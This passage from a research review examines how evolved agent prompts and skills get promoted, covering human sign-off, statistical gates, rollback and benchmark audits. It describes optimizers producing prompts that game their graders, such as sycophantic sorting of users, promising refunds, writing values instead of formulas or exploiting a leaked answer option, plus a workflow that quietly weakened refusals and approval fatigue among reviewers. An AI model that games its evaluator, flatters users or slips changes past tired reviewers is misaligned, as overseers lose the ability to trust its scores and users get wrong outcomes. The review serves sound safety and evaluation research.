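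These figures probably overstate how well human review would work. The monitor was checking for a known exploit, whereas a reviewer at the refund shop wouldn't know which one to look for. Also, three of the four versions of GEPA included an instruction to write exploits into the prompt, because the optimizers seemed to avoid doing so unasked. Without that instruction, which ordinary loops don't include, only one run in Word Chain exploited the reward more than 60% of the time, and recall for that run's prompts was 0.32. One run can't establish a rate, but this one is the closest of these results to a production loop, and it suggests that a prompt can often cause an exploit without stating it.

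Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that need no reasoning because they expected prompts to reveal these better than chains of thought would. For complicated exploits, such as those in coding tasks, they expect chains of thought to be about as revealing as prompts.

### Removing the offending passages

A person who finds a bad instruction can delete it and keep the rest of the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization, and they had Gemini 3 Pro stand in for the human editor. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, Gemini removed the instructions to sort users and flatter the trusting ones. It kept the instructions to answer everyone with empathy and evidence.

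Across the three tasks, sanitization generally lowered measured reward and the exploitation rate, and raised true reward. The Word Chain experiment also compared an editor that knew the specific exploit with one that had only a general definition of reward hacking.

| Word Chain prompt | True reward | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| As evolved | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with the exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
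| Edited with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.06 for the true reward and 6 to 10 points for the exploitation rate, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

It failed in Word Chain because the editor lacked context. One prompt contained the line "Do NOT include critique", which looks like a harmless formatting rule and is an exploit only because every user in this task asks for a critique. The editor never saw the users' messages. A human reviewer who saw only the changed lines could easily make the same mistake.

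Sanitization also conflicts with score-based gates. The edited prompts had a lower measured reward than the originals, so the greedy rule would reject the edits and keep the exploits. A team that lets a reviewer delete passages must therefore let the reviewer's decision override the score, or repair the evaluator and score both versions again.

### What a careful reader can miss

The general objection to relying on sign-off is that readable instructions can have unpredictable effects, as Wahi points out. Some of the sanitized prompts still encouraged the exploit indirectly. One described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which led the model to copy answers from the script more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such a line because it looks odd. AFlow's evolved workflow would be harder to catch, because it weakened the agent's refusals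 without containing anything that looked odd.

An evolved prompt may also show no sign of a fault that the model already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticized its own answers whatever its prompt said, so GEPA had no reason to add an instruction against self-criticism. If the refund agent's model were already inclined to promise refunds, the loop could keep that habit without adding anything about it to the prompt.

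*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) tested an agent that proposed lasting changes to its own behavior and a separate program that replayed cases to decide which changes to keep. Of 383 changes that the program rejected after replay, 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but harmed behavior that the program was protecting. A reviewer who saw only the new rule and the failure it fixed would have had good reason to approve many of these. The program checked at most two protected cases per round, so the true number of such conflicts may be higher. Performance also declined as individually approved rules accumulated, which a reviewer could not have seen by reading one change at a time.

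Supporters of sign-off can reply that reading and testing catch different problems. A manager would immediately reject the prompt that promises every customer a refund, however highly the judge scored it. But the same manager would probably have approved OpsHarness's advice on network faults, because the harm became clear only with further cases. This is a good argument for using both methods, and it means that sign-off can't replace replay testing.

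The reply also assumes that the text is short enough to read. *PREFPO* compares several prompt optimizers and reports that TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their starting length, and that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetition. Biddulph and Carroll found that a model could cut evolved prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the measured reward, and the shorter prompts still stated their exploits. A team could shorten each candidate this way before review, provided it then tests and deploys the short version.

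### What a sign-off should show

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built around human decisions. AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory, and a second part of the system diagnoses failed answers. To improve the rules and prompts behind these diagnoses, a person identifies a recurring error, proposes one limited change, and names in advance the cases it should fix and the control cases it should not affect. The team accepts the change only if the target cases improve and the control cases stay stable.

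The team accepted three of the twelve changes proposed in this way and rejected the rest. Diagnoses matching those of human experts rose from 108 to 123 out of 150, and from 35 to 40 on the 52 cases the team had kept out of its design decisions. The team also reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, and this still altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. A reviewer shown ten changed cases therefore needs to know how many would have changed anyway.

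Some decisions still need human judgment after all the tests have run. One edit to an assistant's prompt led the assistant to ask fewer unnecessary questions, but also led it to sometimes leave out questions about details it needed. The helpful changes outnumbered the harmful ones by about four to one. Jiang and colleagues leave it to experts to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, since it depends on how much each kind of mistake harms users.

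For the refund shop, a useful sign-off would put four things in front of the reviewer.

| What the reviewer sees | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every line added or removed since a person last approved the prompt | A new line telling upset customers that a refund is on its way | An instruction that pleases the judge |
| Cases won and lost, next to the number that change when the incumbent runs twice | Thirteen fixed and nine broken, when a rerun alone changes six | Harm to customers whom the incumbent helped |
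| Full transcripts | The conversations whose scores rose most | A high score with the wrong outcome |
| New tools, permissions or data | Refunds above $200 without a manager | More power to do damage |

A reviewer is more likely to find an exploit in the conversations whose scores rose most than in a random sample. If one reply in 200 contains a false promise, a random sample of 20 has less than a 10% chance of including it, but an exploit that helped the candidate win should be among the largest gains. The reviewer should also read a few typical customer requests to avoid repeating the Word Chain editor's mistake.

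A change in permissions needs a description of its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the user faced a request for approval that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving a command that runs a setup script, for instance, authorizes whatever the script contains. The shop's manager would learn more from "Can now pay out $500 without asking staff" than from the edited tool definition.

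It may also help to show reviewers some of the information only after they have made an initial judgment. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), eight experts reviewed proposed revisions to an evolution loop. Each expert read the original rule and the evidence, then chose a direction for the revision before seeing the machine's proposal. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. *ModularRSI* (2026) uses a language model as its reviewer and withholds the score, so the model has to judge whether the change addresses a failure visible in the transcripts. A human reviewer could likewise write down a verdict on the text before seeing the candidate's score. Neither paper establishes that this order leads to better decisions, but it adds little work and makes it harder to approve a change just because the score went up.

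A summary written by a model is less certain to help the reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems, but they did not find additional serious ones or save time. The reviews drew the developers' attention to the points the model had raised. If a team wants a summary, the reviewer should read the changed lines first.

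### How well people review what machines propose

Even a well-designed sign-off depends on the reviewer's attention. Two problems recur in the research. Reviewers lose attention when they have to answer too many requests (approval fatigue), and they tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them (automation bias). Most of the evidence comes from people supervising coding agents and other assistants, so it applies only indirectly to evolved prompts.

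Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937, according to Hyrax, a software vendor's blog. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default at the time, but the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

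In the same account, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests, which is more hopeful for sign-off. The difference may arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. But plans are also rarer, longer and written to be read, and in those respects an evolved prompt is closer to a plan than to a single command.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Much of this was harmless, as 30 of 34 people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the figure is 32%, which includes reading private messages and permanently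 deleting an old timesheet. Participants had only 18 decisions to make, so fatigue is unlikely to fully explain these approvals. An unrequested action can also look helpful if its description sounds reasonable.

Records of code review show how hard it is to tell whether people are really checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Among 33,596 written by AI agents, 61% received no review. But machine-written code did not seem to be neglected compared with people's code in projects where the researchers could compare the two. There, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of people's received no review, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of people's.

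On the agents' pull requests, 26% of the human reviewers' comments were instructions to an AI assistant, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. The remaining comments included brief notes of approval and detailed criticism. A log that shows a human name beside every promotion is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the changes.

A team also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop requiring sign-off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If a gate stopped requiring sign-off for a type of edit after 50 approvals in a row, it might be relying on approvals the reviewer gave out of boredom.

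The shop could measure its reviewers as it measures its judge, by occasionally inserting a harmful edit into the queue and recording whether anyone rejects it. It would have to block those edits from deployment even if a reviewer approved them. The shop could also easily copy a safeguard from AskALCF, which records items a reviewer leaves unanswered as uncertain, never as agreement.

### Approving each change or a range of changes

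A team with little time for review can decide which kinds of change are acceptable and let the loop make those without sign-off. Engineers disagree about which changes those should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each new skill before it enters the production library, and treats this as essential in healthcare, finance and law.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, would let many such changes through unattended if two conditions are met. The platform must have kept the old version, so that it can restore it without generating a new one. It must also have measured its evaluator's agreement with a trusted reference and found it above a set level. If either condition fails, the platform refuses the change and records the reason for a person to see. On their own platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can run unattended,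 but changes to weights need human sign-off.

The second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. One of the platform's language-model judges was supposed to lower its score when a few examples dominated a set of training data. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score however unbalanced the data were, and no error appeared. Wang and Qi do not recommend a particular level of agreement, because the right one depends on the platform.

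Like Biddulph and Carroll, they start from the fact that text is separate from the weights, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Text is easy to read, which favors human review, but it is also easy to restore, which makes review seem less necessary. The rule's weakness is that it considers only how easily a team can undo a change and ignores what the change does. It would treat rewording a greeting the same as doubling the refund limit.

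Regulators have had to settle a similar question for products that people depend on. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 18, 2025) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI seek approval for future changes in advance. The plan covers the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance also describes when a modification still requires a new application. It is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

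The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. It is unclear whether an agent with a fixed model and an evolving prompt "continues to learn" in this sense.

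The Act's separate rule on human oversight requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The rule covers supervision of the system in use and does not require a person to approve every new prompt. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside both the American and European rules, but the shop could use their method.

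Whether approving a range catches more harm than approving each change depends on how attention declines. Let a be the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch when they read everything, and b the larger share that they catch when they read only a few. Let s be the share of harmful changes that fall outside the permitted range and so reach a reviewer. Approving a range catches more if:

s × b > a

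In Anthropic's test, b is 17% and a is 5%, so s must exceed about 29%. A range that sent even a third of the harmful changes to a fresh reviewer would do better than having a tired one read them all. Those rates come from commands in coding sessions. A team whose loop produces one candidate a month doesn't have this problem, because it can read every one.

Yan's experiment shows that a range offers little protection when it mostly defers decisions. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved each action separately. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through 15. The "never"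 rules blocked 31. Yan can't say why people approved more readily after setting rules, and some of this group joined after random assignment had ended.

The refund shop could therefore let the loop add product facts and reword explanations, provided each candidate passes the replay and the statistical test. A person would have to approve any change to who gets a refund, how much the agent can pay, which tools and data it can use, or how the gate works. To prevent bio-creep, the shop should also limit how much the prompt can change before a person rereads all of it, for example to ten edits or one month of edits.

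The hard part is deciding which edits need sign-off. A fixed check can spot a new tool or a changed dollar amount, but it may miss an instruction like "be generous when the customer is upset", which alters the refund policy without mentioning refunds. The shop could have a reviewer read a random sample of the edits that went through without sign-off. If all 60 edits in the sample were correctly classified, the true share of misclassified edits among those that went through could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

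## Whether chance or exploitation is the larger problem

Supporters of statistical tests and supporters of fixed checks disagree partly because they worry about different mistakes. If evolution loops mostly keep candidates that scored well by chance, teams need more evidence for each decision. But if the loops mostly keep candidates that exploit the evaluator, teams need a better evaluator, because more runs with the old one will repeat the wrong score.

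Two checks can separate these mistakes. Rerunning a candidate on the same cases with the same evaluator removes a gain that came from luck, but not one that came from exploiting the evaluator. Correcting the evaluator and rescoring the candidate removes the gain from exploitation. *The Resolution Hypothesis* reports both checks, and its results suggest that chance caused most small gains and evaluator flaws caused most of the largest ones.

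The study covers seven evolution methods and six models. Four of the methods evolve text. They include GEPA and *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026), a pared-down loop for improving skill documents. The other three evolve the agent's harness. The researchers completed 1,030 evolution runs on four benchmarks and collected over 2.1 million test attempts. They hypothesize that loops stall because evaluations are too noisy to identify better candidates, even when the proposer has written some.

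### How much scores vary

The score of an evolved agent varies for two reasons. The same agent scores differently each time it takes the test, and separate runs of one evolution method produce agents of different quality. Let σ be the standard deviation from the first cause and τ the standard deviation from the second. Then:

variance of a reported score = σ² + τ²

For GEPA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench, σ was 4.0 points and τ was 1.5. The score from one evolution run, tested once, therefore had a standard deviation of 4.3 points (√(4.0² + 1.5²)). GEPA's average gain over the unevolved agent was about 1 point.

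When a gate compares two fixed agents, the only source of error is the noise in their scores, σ. If σ is 4.0 points and each agent takes the test once, a candidate that is truly 3 points better will score lower than the incumbent about 30% of the time. Averaging 16 tests of each agent would cut the noise in each agent's score to 1.0 point, and the better candidate would almost always score higher.

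A researcher who compares two evolution methods also faces τ. To detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about this many runs:

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

In nine papers on agent evolution, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting that margin takes about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Most of the papers report a single score without stating how many runs produced it, and none reports an error range. On Terminal-Bench, a comparison with one run per method would identify the best of four text-evolving methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

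### The evidence for chance

The experiment tested selection separately from proposal by running a fixed pool of 100 skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Within each task, a selection rule received the result of one attempt per skill, or two for the rules that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite use. The language-model judges read a full transcript without being told whether the attempt had passed. The remaining attempts were used to estimate which skills were really better.

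| Selection rule | Picked the better of two skills | Share of accepted skills that were worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 30.5% |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% | 62.1% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% | 59.4% |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% | 31.6% |
| Three designs of language-model judge | 45.4% to 49.0% | 39.0% to 57.6% |

The last column is too uncertain to rank the rules, with intervals as wide as 46 points on either side. The middle column is more precise, but a result near 50% is less surprising than it looks. Suppose the better skill succeeds with probability p₁ and the worse one with probability p₂. If ties go to a random choice, one attempt each identifies the better skill with probability:

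1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2

A skill that is 5 points better will therefore win only 52.5% of such comparisons. An ordinary loop, however, adds up results across its validation tasks. With 18 independent attempts per skill and success rates near 50%, the better skill would win about 62% of the time. With 288 attempts, it would win about 89% of the time. The experiment shows that one attempt is nearly useless for choosing between similar skills, but it doesn't show that every loop selects at random.

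A second experiment is closer to what real loops do. The researchers retested 119 agent versions from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite runs on Terminal-Bench, usually eight times each, on the same 18 validation tasks. The loops had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, or one to two tasks out of 18. On retesting, the changes ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points. Because the tasks and the evaluator were the same, neither overfitting to those tasks nor an exploit can explain the loss. This is the strongest evidence that chance alone can make a loop appear to improve.

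The pools contained useful candidates, though probably fewer than the headline figure suggests. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on ten new tasks, 8.3 points above the pool's average. Each skill had 160 attempts, so the standard error of its score could be up to 4 points. With an error that large, the best of 100 equally good skills could score up to 10 points above the average by chance, so the 8.3-point lead is weak evidence by itself that the top skill was better than the rest.

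After the researchers corrected for this kind of luck, choosing the best skill separately for each task added about 3.4 points. The estimate depends on how much variation between skills the statistical model assumes. Under one alternative setting, it fell to 2.2 points, and the uncertainty range for the real pool overlapped the range for simulated pools of equally good skills.

In another experiment, more evidence did seem to help. The researchers ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 validation attempts per candidate on each task instead of one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With only one attempt, a mediocre candidate sometimes scored 80% by luck and became the incumbent. Later candidates couldn't beat that score, which is the problem Hu and Tang had suspected with the greedy rule, and the loop stalled within four rounds. The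 researchers give no error ranges for these gains, and validating each candidate took 16 times as many attempts.

### The evidence for exploitation

Chance can't explain the gains of 10 to 40 points reported for evolution methods on several benchmarks. Researchers audited the largest of these gains on 12 benchmarks with three models. A language model read the evolved text and flagged instructions that might explain each gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a short rule, and added it to the unevolved agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

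They then corrected the evaluations that had flaws and rescored the evolved agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Flaw in the evaluation | Gain before correction | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | The grader treats every formula as an empty cell | 29 to 38 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One type of answer option is correct whenever it appears | 27 to 37 | −1.7 to 0.0 |
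| AIME 2025 | The grader accepts only a bare whole number | −0.5 to 55 | −0.2 to 2.5 |
| OfficeQA | The released version omits an instruction about answer format | 1 to 21 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| HotpotQA | The grader rejects correct answers in different words | 7 to 23 | 5.5 to 7.6 |

LiveMathematicianBench questions require choosing the strongest statement that can be proved. Some include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result is provable. That option was the right answer in all 85 questions where it appeared, including 46 of the 106 test questions. An agent could answer those 46 without doing any mathematics, and the evolved skill's whole gain came from them. A single-sentence instruction recovered at most about half of that gain. The evolved skill worked better because it gave a reason to choose the option, made it the default, and repeated the instruction just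 before the answer.

Some of these gains are more worrying than others. An agent that learns to write "42" instead of "The answer is 42" may be more useful to software that expects a number. But in SpreadsheetBench, 151 of the 281 test tasks ask for a formula. An agent that writes the computed value instead passes the grader, but the user gets a number that won't update when the data change. The drop from 17.6 to 0.8 therefore includes both harmless formatting and behavior that fails the user, and the study doesn't separate the two.

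The SpreadsheetBench results also show how chance and exploitation interact, because the loops reliably kept a behavior when its effect was large and mostly lost it when the effect was close to the noise. Writing values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points under the original grader, and this behavior appeared in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano. Under the corrected grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points because the replacement software couldn't calculate some formulas. That is two or three tasks on a validation set of 39, and only 2 of 12 newly evolved skills kept the behavior.

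Large gains can come from real improvements. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, where the audit found no shortcut, two methods that evolve the harness gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and correcting that setting alone gained 29 points in one run. On HoVer, which tests fact-checking across several documents, evolved search strategies gained 8 to 13 points.

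The audit also can't show how often loops find exploits, because the researchers chose the largest gains. They wrote each rule after reading the evolved text, so the test shows that one rule was enough to produce a gain but not that the rest of the text was worthless.

### Why a strict test passes an exploit

A statistical gate tests whether a candidate's higher score is repeatable, and a higher score gained by exploiting the grader usually is. Suppose a loop validates candidates on 39 spreadsheet tasks. One candidate writes values instead of formulas, which makes the flawed grader pass 11 more tasks and fail none that used to pass. Another makes a real improvement that fixes three tasks and breaks one.

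| Gate | Exploit: 11 fixed, none broken | Real improvement: 3 fixed, 1 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Accept | Accept |
| PACE, which requires a wealth of 20 | Accept (wealth reaches 86) | Reject (wealth ends at 1.7) |
| SAGE's test at the 5% level, with a weight of 2 | Accept (p = 0.01) | Reject (p = 0.59) |

SAGE's cap on regressions doesn't stop the exploit, because the exploit causes no regressions that the grader can detect. Adding tasks doesn't stop it either. On 281 tasks, the exploit would win about 80 more comparisons than it lost, enough to pass even the hundredth test under the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget. ZayxShawn notes that a large gain can pass PACE after a handful of discordant pairs. That is useful when the gain is real, but PACE doesn't measure whether it is.

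A stricter test can raise the proportion of exploits among the changes it promotes. Suppose a loop proposes 100 changes, of which 2 are exploits, 20 are small improvements and 78 do nothing. The greedy rule might accept both exploits, half of the improvements and 38% of the useless changes. Exploits would then be 2 of about 42 promotions, or 5%. A strict test might accept both exploits, 10% of the improvements and 1% of the useless changes, so exploits would be 2 of about 5 promotions, or 40%. The strict test still blocks dozens of useless changes, but a team that treats its approval as proof of quality would be much more likely to mistake an exploit for an improvement when looking at any one promoted change.

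### Whether SAGE's gains include shortcuts

SAGE scored higher than the greedy rule in every test that Wang and colleagues ran, but the audit found shortcuts in four of the five benchmarks they used, or in close variants of those benchmarks. The four are LiveMathematicianBench, SpreadsheetBench, SearchQA and OfficeQA Pro, and the fifth is ALFWorld.

The papers don't give enough detail to tell whether they used the same grader versions. SAGE follows the setup of *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which scored each benchmark by its own pass-or-fail measure or by exact match. *SkillOpt* reported that evolved skills raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8% to 80.7% on SpreadsheetBench and from 37.6% to 66.9% on LiveMathematicianBench. The audit examined the versions released later with SkillOpt-Lite. SAGE's paper doesn't state which version of each grader it used, how many test tasks there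 were, or how the agents scored before evolution.

With DeepSeek-V4, all eight results for SAGE and the greedy rule on the four benchmarks match a whole number of tasks out of 82. For example, 34.15% is 28 out of 82. This suggests that each test set had 82 tasks. The audited versions have between 106 and 1,400, so the test sets probably differ from them, although the questions and graders may share the same flaws.

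| Benchmark | SAGE's average gain over the greedy rule | Shortcut in the audited version |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMathematicianBench | 15.4 points | Yes |
| OfficeQA | 12.8 points | Yes |
| ALFWorld | 6.8 points | None found |
| SearchQA | 6.0 points | Yes |
| SpreadsheetBench | 2.6 points | Yes |

The two largest gains are on benchmarks with shortcuts, so exploiting those shortcuts may explain them. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the many regressions that the greedy rule allowed on those benchmarks. Both explanations could be true, because a gate that protects what already scores well would also stop later edits from removing a shortcut.

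The SpreadsheetBench results point the other way. SAGE's agent scored 51.2% with DeepSeek-V4. In the audit, a DeepSeek agent scored 43.4% without the rule about writing values and 69.1% with it. If SAGE's grader had the same flaw, its agent probably hadn't fully adopted the shortcut.

The ALFWorld results are therefore better evidence for SAGE than the larger gains on mathematics and office questions. Rescoring the finished skill documents on mathematics questions without the leaked option would resolve part of the doubt with little effort.

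### Weak proposals, task order and exact scores

The evidence on choosing between candidates comes from skills on Terminal-Bench, and the two pools of 100 used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Scores on SpreadsheetBench vary much less, so selection may work better there. Weak candidates may also be a larger part of the problem than the hypothesis implies. If perfect selection from 100 skills adds only about 3.4 points while roughly half of all attempts fail, improving the loop will require better candidates as well as better tests.

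In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) blame proposals that fit their training tasks too closely. They optimized an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks and then tested it on those tasks plus ten new ones. GEPA raised the agent's score on the original tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but the optimized agent scored 54.5% on all 22 tasks, compared with 56.8% for the unoptimized agent.

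Each task had only two attempts, so the gain of two attempts out of 24 and the loss of one out of 44 could both easily be luck. The text of the prompt is better evidence, since it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons named after individual tasks and details copied from them. The researchers' own method, which rejects any change that breaks a solved task during the search, scored highest throughout. But they work for the company that makes it, and each method was run only once.

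Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found that the order of tasks can decide whether an agent improves. They tested two systems that let web-browsing agents learn from their own notes. In the usual order, which mostly runs from easy to hard, one system scored 1.5 points higher than an agent without notes, but with three runs, that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the system scored 4.5 points below that agent. Giving it more information about the environment and the grading recovered 31% of the loss.

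Neither system tests a new note before keeping it, so these results don't show what a gate would have done. But in one of the failures, which began with luck, an agent used a geometric formula to estimate distance when a map website failed to load, and was occasionally right. It saved the formula as a lesson and reused it more and more in later tasks. A replay on several map tasks might have shown how unreliable the estimate was.

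In program evolution, by contrast, the loop evolves a program that solves the task directly, and the evaluator can often score it exactly, with no language model making random choices during the test. *The Resolution Hypothesis* points to steady gains in GPU kernels, abstract puzzles and Atari games, and leaves open whether noise limits this kind of search. Exact scoring removes most of the variation between runs of the same program, though a program can still do well on the chosen test cases by chance. It does not prevent exploits, as the kernels that defeated their timing tests show, and it may even help the search find small exploits that noise would hide.

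An exact rule can also measure too little. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied three evolution methods on Gomoku, a board game where players try to get five stones in a row. A program determined which moves were good in each position.

- One agent wrote notes about its games, and its share of good moves rose. But this was only because it made fewer illegal moves, and its choices among legal moves did not improve.
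- Another built a library of skills and learned to create four in a row with both ends open, which it did in all 20 test games, up from none. It then missed the winning move in all 20, because its code blocked the opponent first.
- A third evolved its strategy as code, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's method. An early version played good moves in 522 positions where the original had failed and lost 139. Two later versions only lost positions, and the last barely changed its play, yet the score that guided the search had more than doubled between the first version and the last.

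Removing noise from the judgment of each move didn't make the overall measures reliable. The failures are single examples from one game, so they can't show how common such failures are, but they can be explained without chance in the evaluator.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody has yet varied the amount of evidence and the quality of the evaluator in the same experiment. A team could run one proposer under four conditions, using either one or 16 tests per candidate and either the flawed evaluator or a corrected one. It would then score every final agent with a third evaluator that was not used in the search.

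| Change to the loop | Expected result if chance is the larger problem | Expected result if exploitation is the larger problem |
|---|---|---|
| More tests, same evaluator | True performance rises | The score rises, but true performance doesn't |
| Corrected evaluator, same number of tests | True performance changes little | True performance rises |

If neither change helped, alone or together, weak proposals would probably be the cause. The team should shuffle the tasks differently in each run and give every condition the same total compute, so loops that use 16 tests per candidate would try fewer candidates.

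Existing results suggest that exploitation is the larger problem until the evaluator is corrected, and chance is the larger problem afterward. *The Resolution Hypothesis* reports that when skills and prompts were evolved with corrected evaluators on OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, seven of the eight average gains were below 2 points. Correcting the evaluator removed the false gains but didn't produce many real ones. More tests per candidate are then worth running, because the remaining improvements are small enough for random variation to hide.

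The experiment would be practical on some benchmarks. With many final tests per agent, detecting a 3.4-point difference between two conditions on OfficeQA takes about five runs per condition. Detecting a 3.4-point change in the benefit of extra tests when the evaluator is corrected takes about ten runs per condition, or 40 across the four conditions. The team could also plant one known exploit and one small, known improvement among the proposals and count how often each condition promotes them.

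## What strict gates cost, and whether rollback can replace them

Once a team has corrected its evaluator, most of the remaining improvements are small, and confirming a small improvement takes many test cases. The team can gather that evidence before release, or it can release sooner, watch the results and restore the old version if something goes wrong. The right balance between the two depends on how many cases strict tests need, how many improvements they miss, and how much of the harm from a bad change the team can undo.

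### How many cases a 3-point gain requires

Suppose a candidate is truly 3 percentage points better than the incumbent. The team wants at most a 5% chance of promoting a candidate that is no better, and an 80% chance of promoting this one. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. Let μ be the true gain, α the chance of a false commit and β the chance of missing the improvement, here 20%. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired cases that is always enough for one simple test, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1:

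n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With these values, 2/μ² is about 2,222 and the squared bracket is about 9.0, so the test needs about 20,000 cases.

A normal approximation gives a far smaller number. Suppose 10% of the cases are discordant pairs. With a 3-point gain, the candidate alone is right on 6.5% of cases and the incumbent alone on 3.5%. Each case then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the comparison, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099. The normal cut-offs for 5% error and 80% power are 1.645 and 0.842, so:

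n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.099 / 0.03² ≈ 680

The general formula requires about 29 times as many cases because it assumes much less. It covers the worst possibility, in which the two versions disagree on nearly every case and the variance is about ten times as large. The remaining factor of about three comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every possible distribution of scores and so overstates how often an average is far from the true value. Wu and colleagues describe their figure as sufficient for that test, not as the minimum that any test could need.

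A team can estimate its own share of discordant pairs from a pilot run. The share is higher for an agent whose answers vary between runs, and a higher share raises the number of cases required.

| True gain | General bound | 10% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 180,000 | 6,200 | 18,500 |
| 3 points | 20,000 | 680 | 2,050 |
| 5 points | 7,200 | 240 | 740 |

When the error budget covers a whole run, the error allowance for each attempt is smaller, which raises the number of cases needed from 680 to about 1,900 by the tenth attempt.

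The choice of test also affects how many cases a gate needs. PACE stakes half its wealth on every discordant pair, which suits large gains. For this candidate, it would need roughly 1,500 cases on average to reach its threshold, whereas a stake of 30% would need roughly 700. The team doesn't know the true gain in advance, so it can't be sure of choosing the best stake. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the starting wealth among several stakes before the test begins. Picking the most successful stake afterward would invalidate the error limit.

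Waiting for evidence also delays the benefit of a better candidate. Suppose the refund shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and its staff can confirm the right outcome for 100 of them. Collecting 680 confirmed cases takes about a week. If the candidate is 3 percentage points better, the shop misses 60 correct outcomes a day while it waits, or about 400 in all.

### Good changes that strict gates reject

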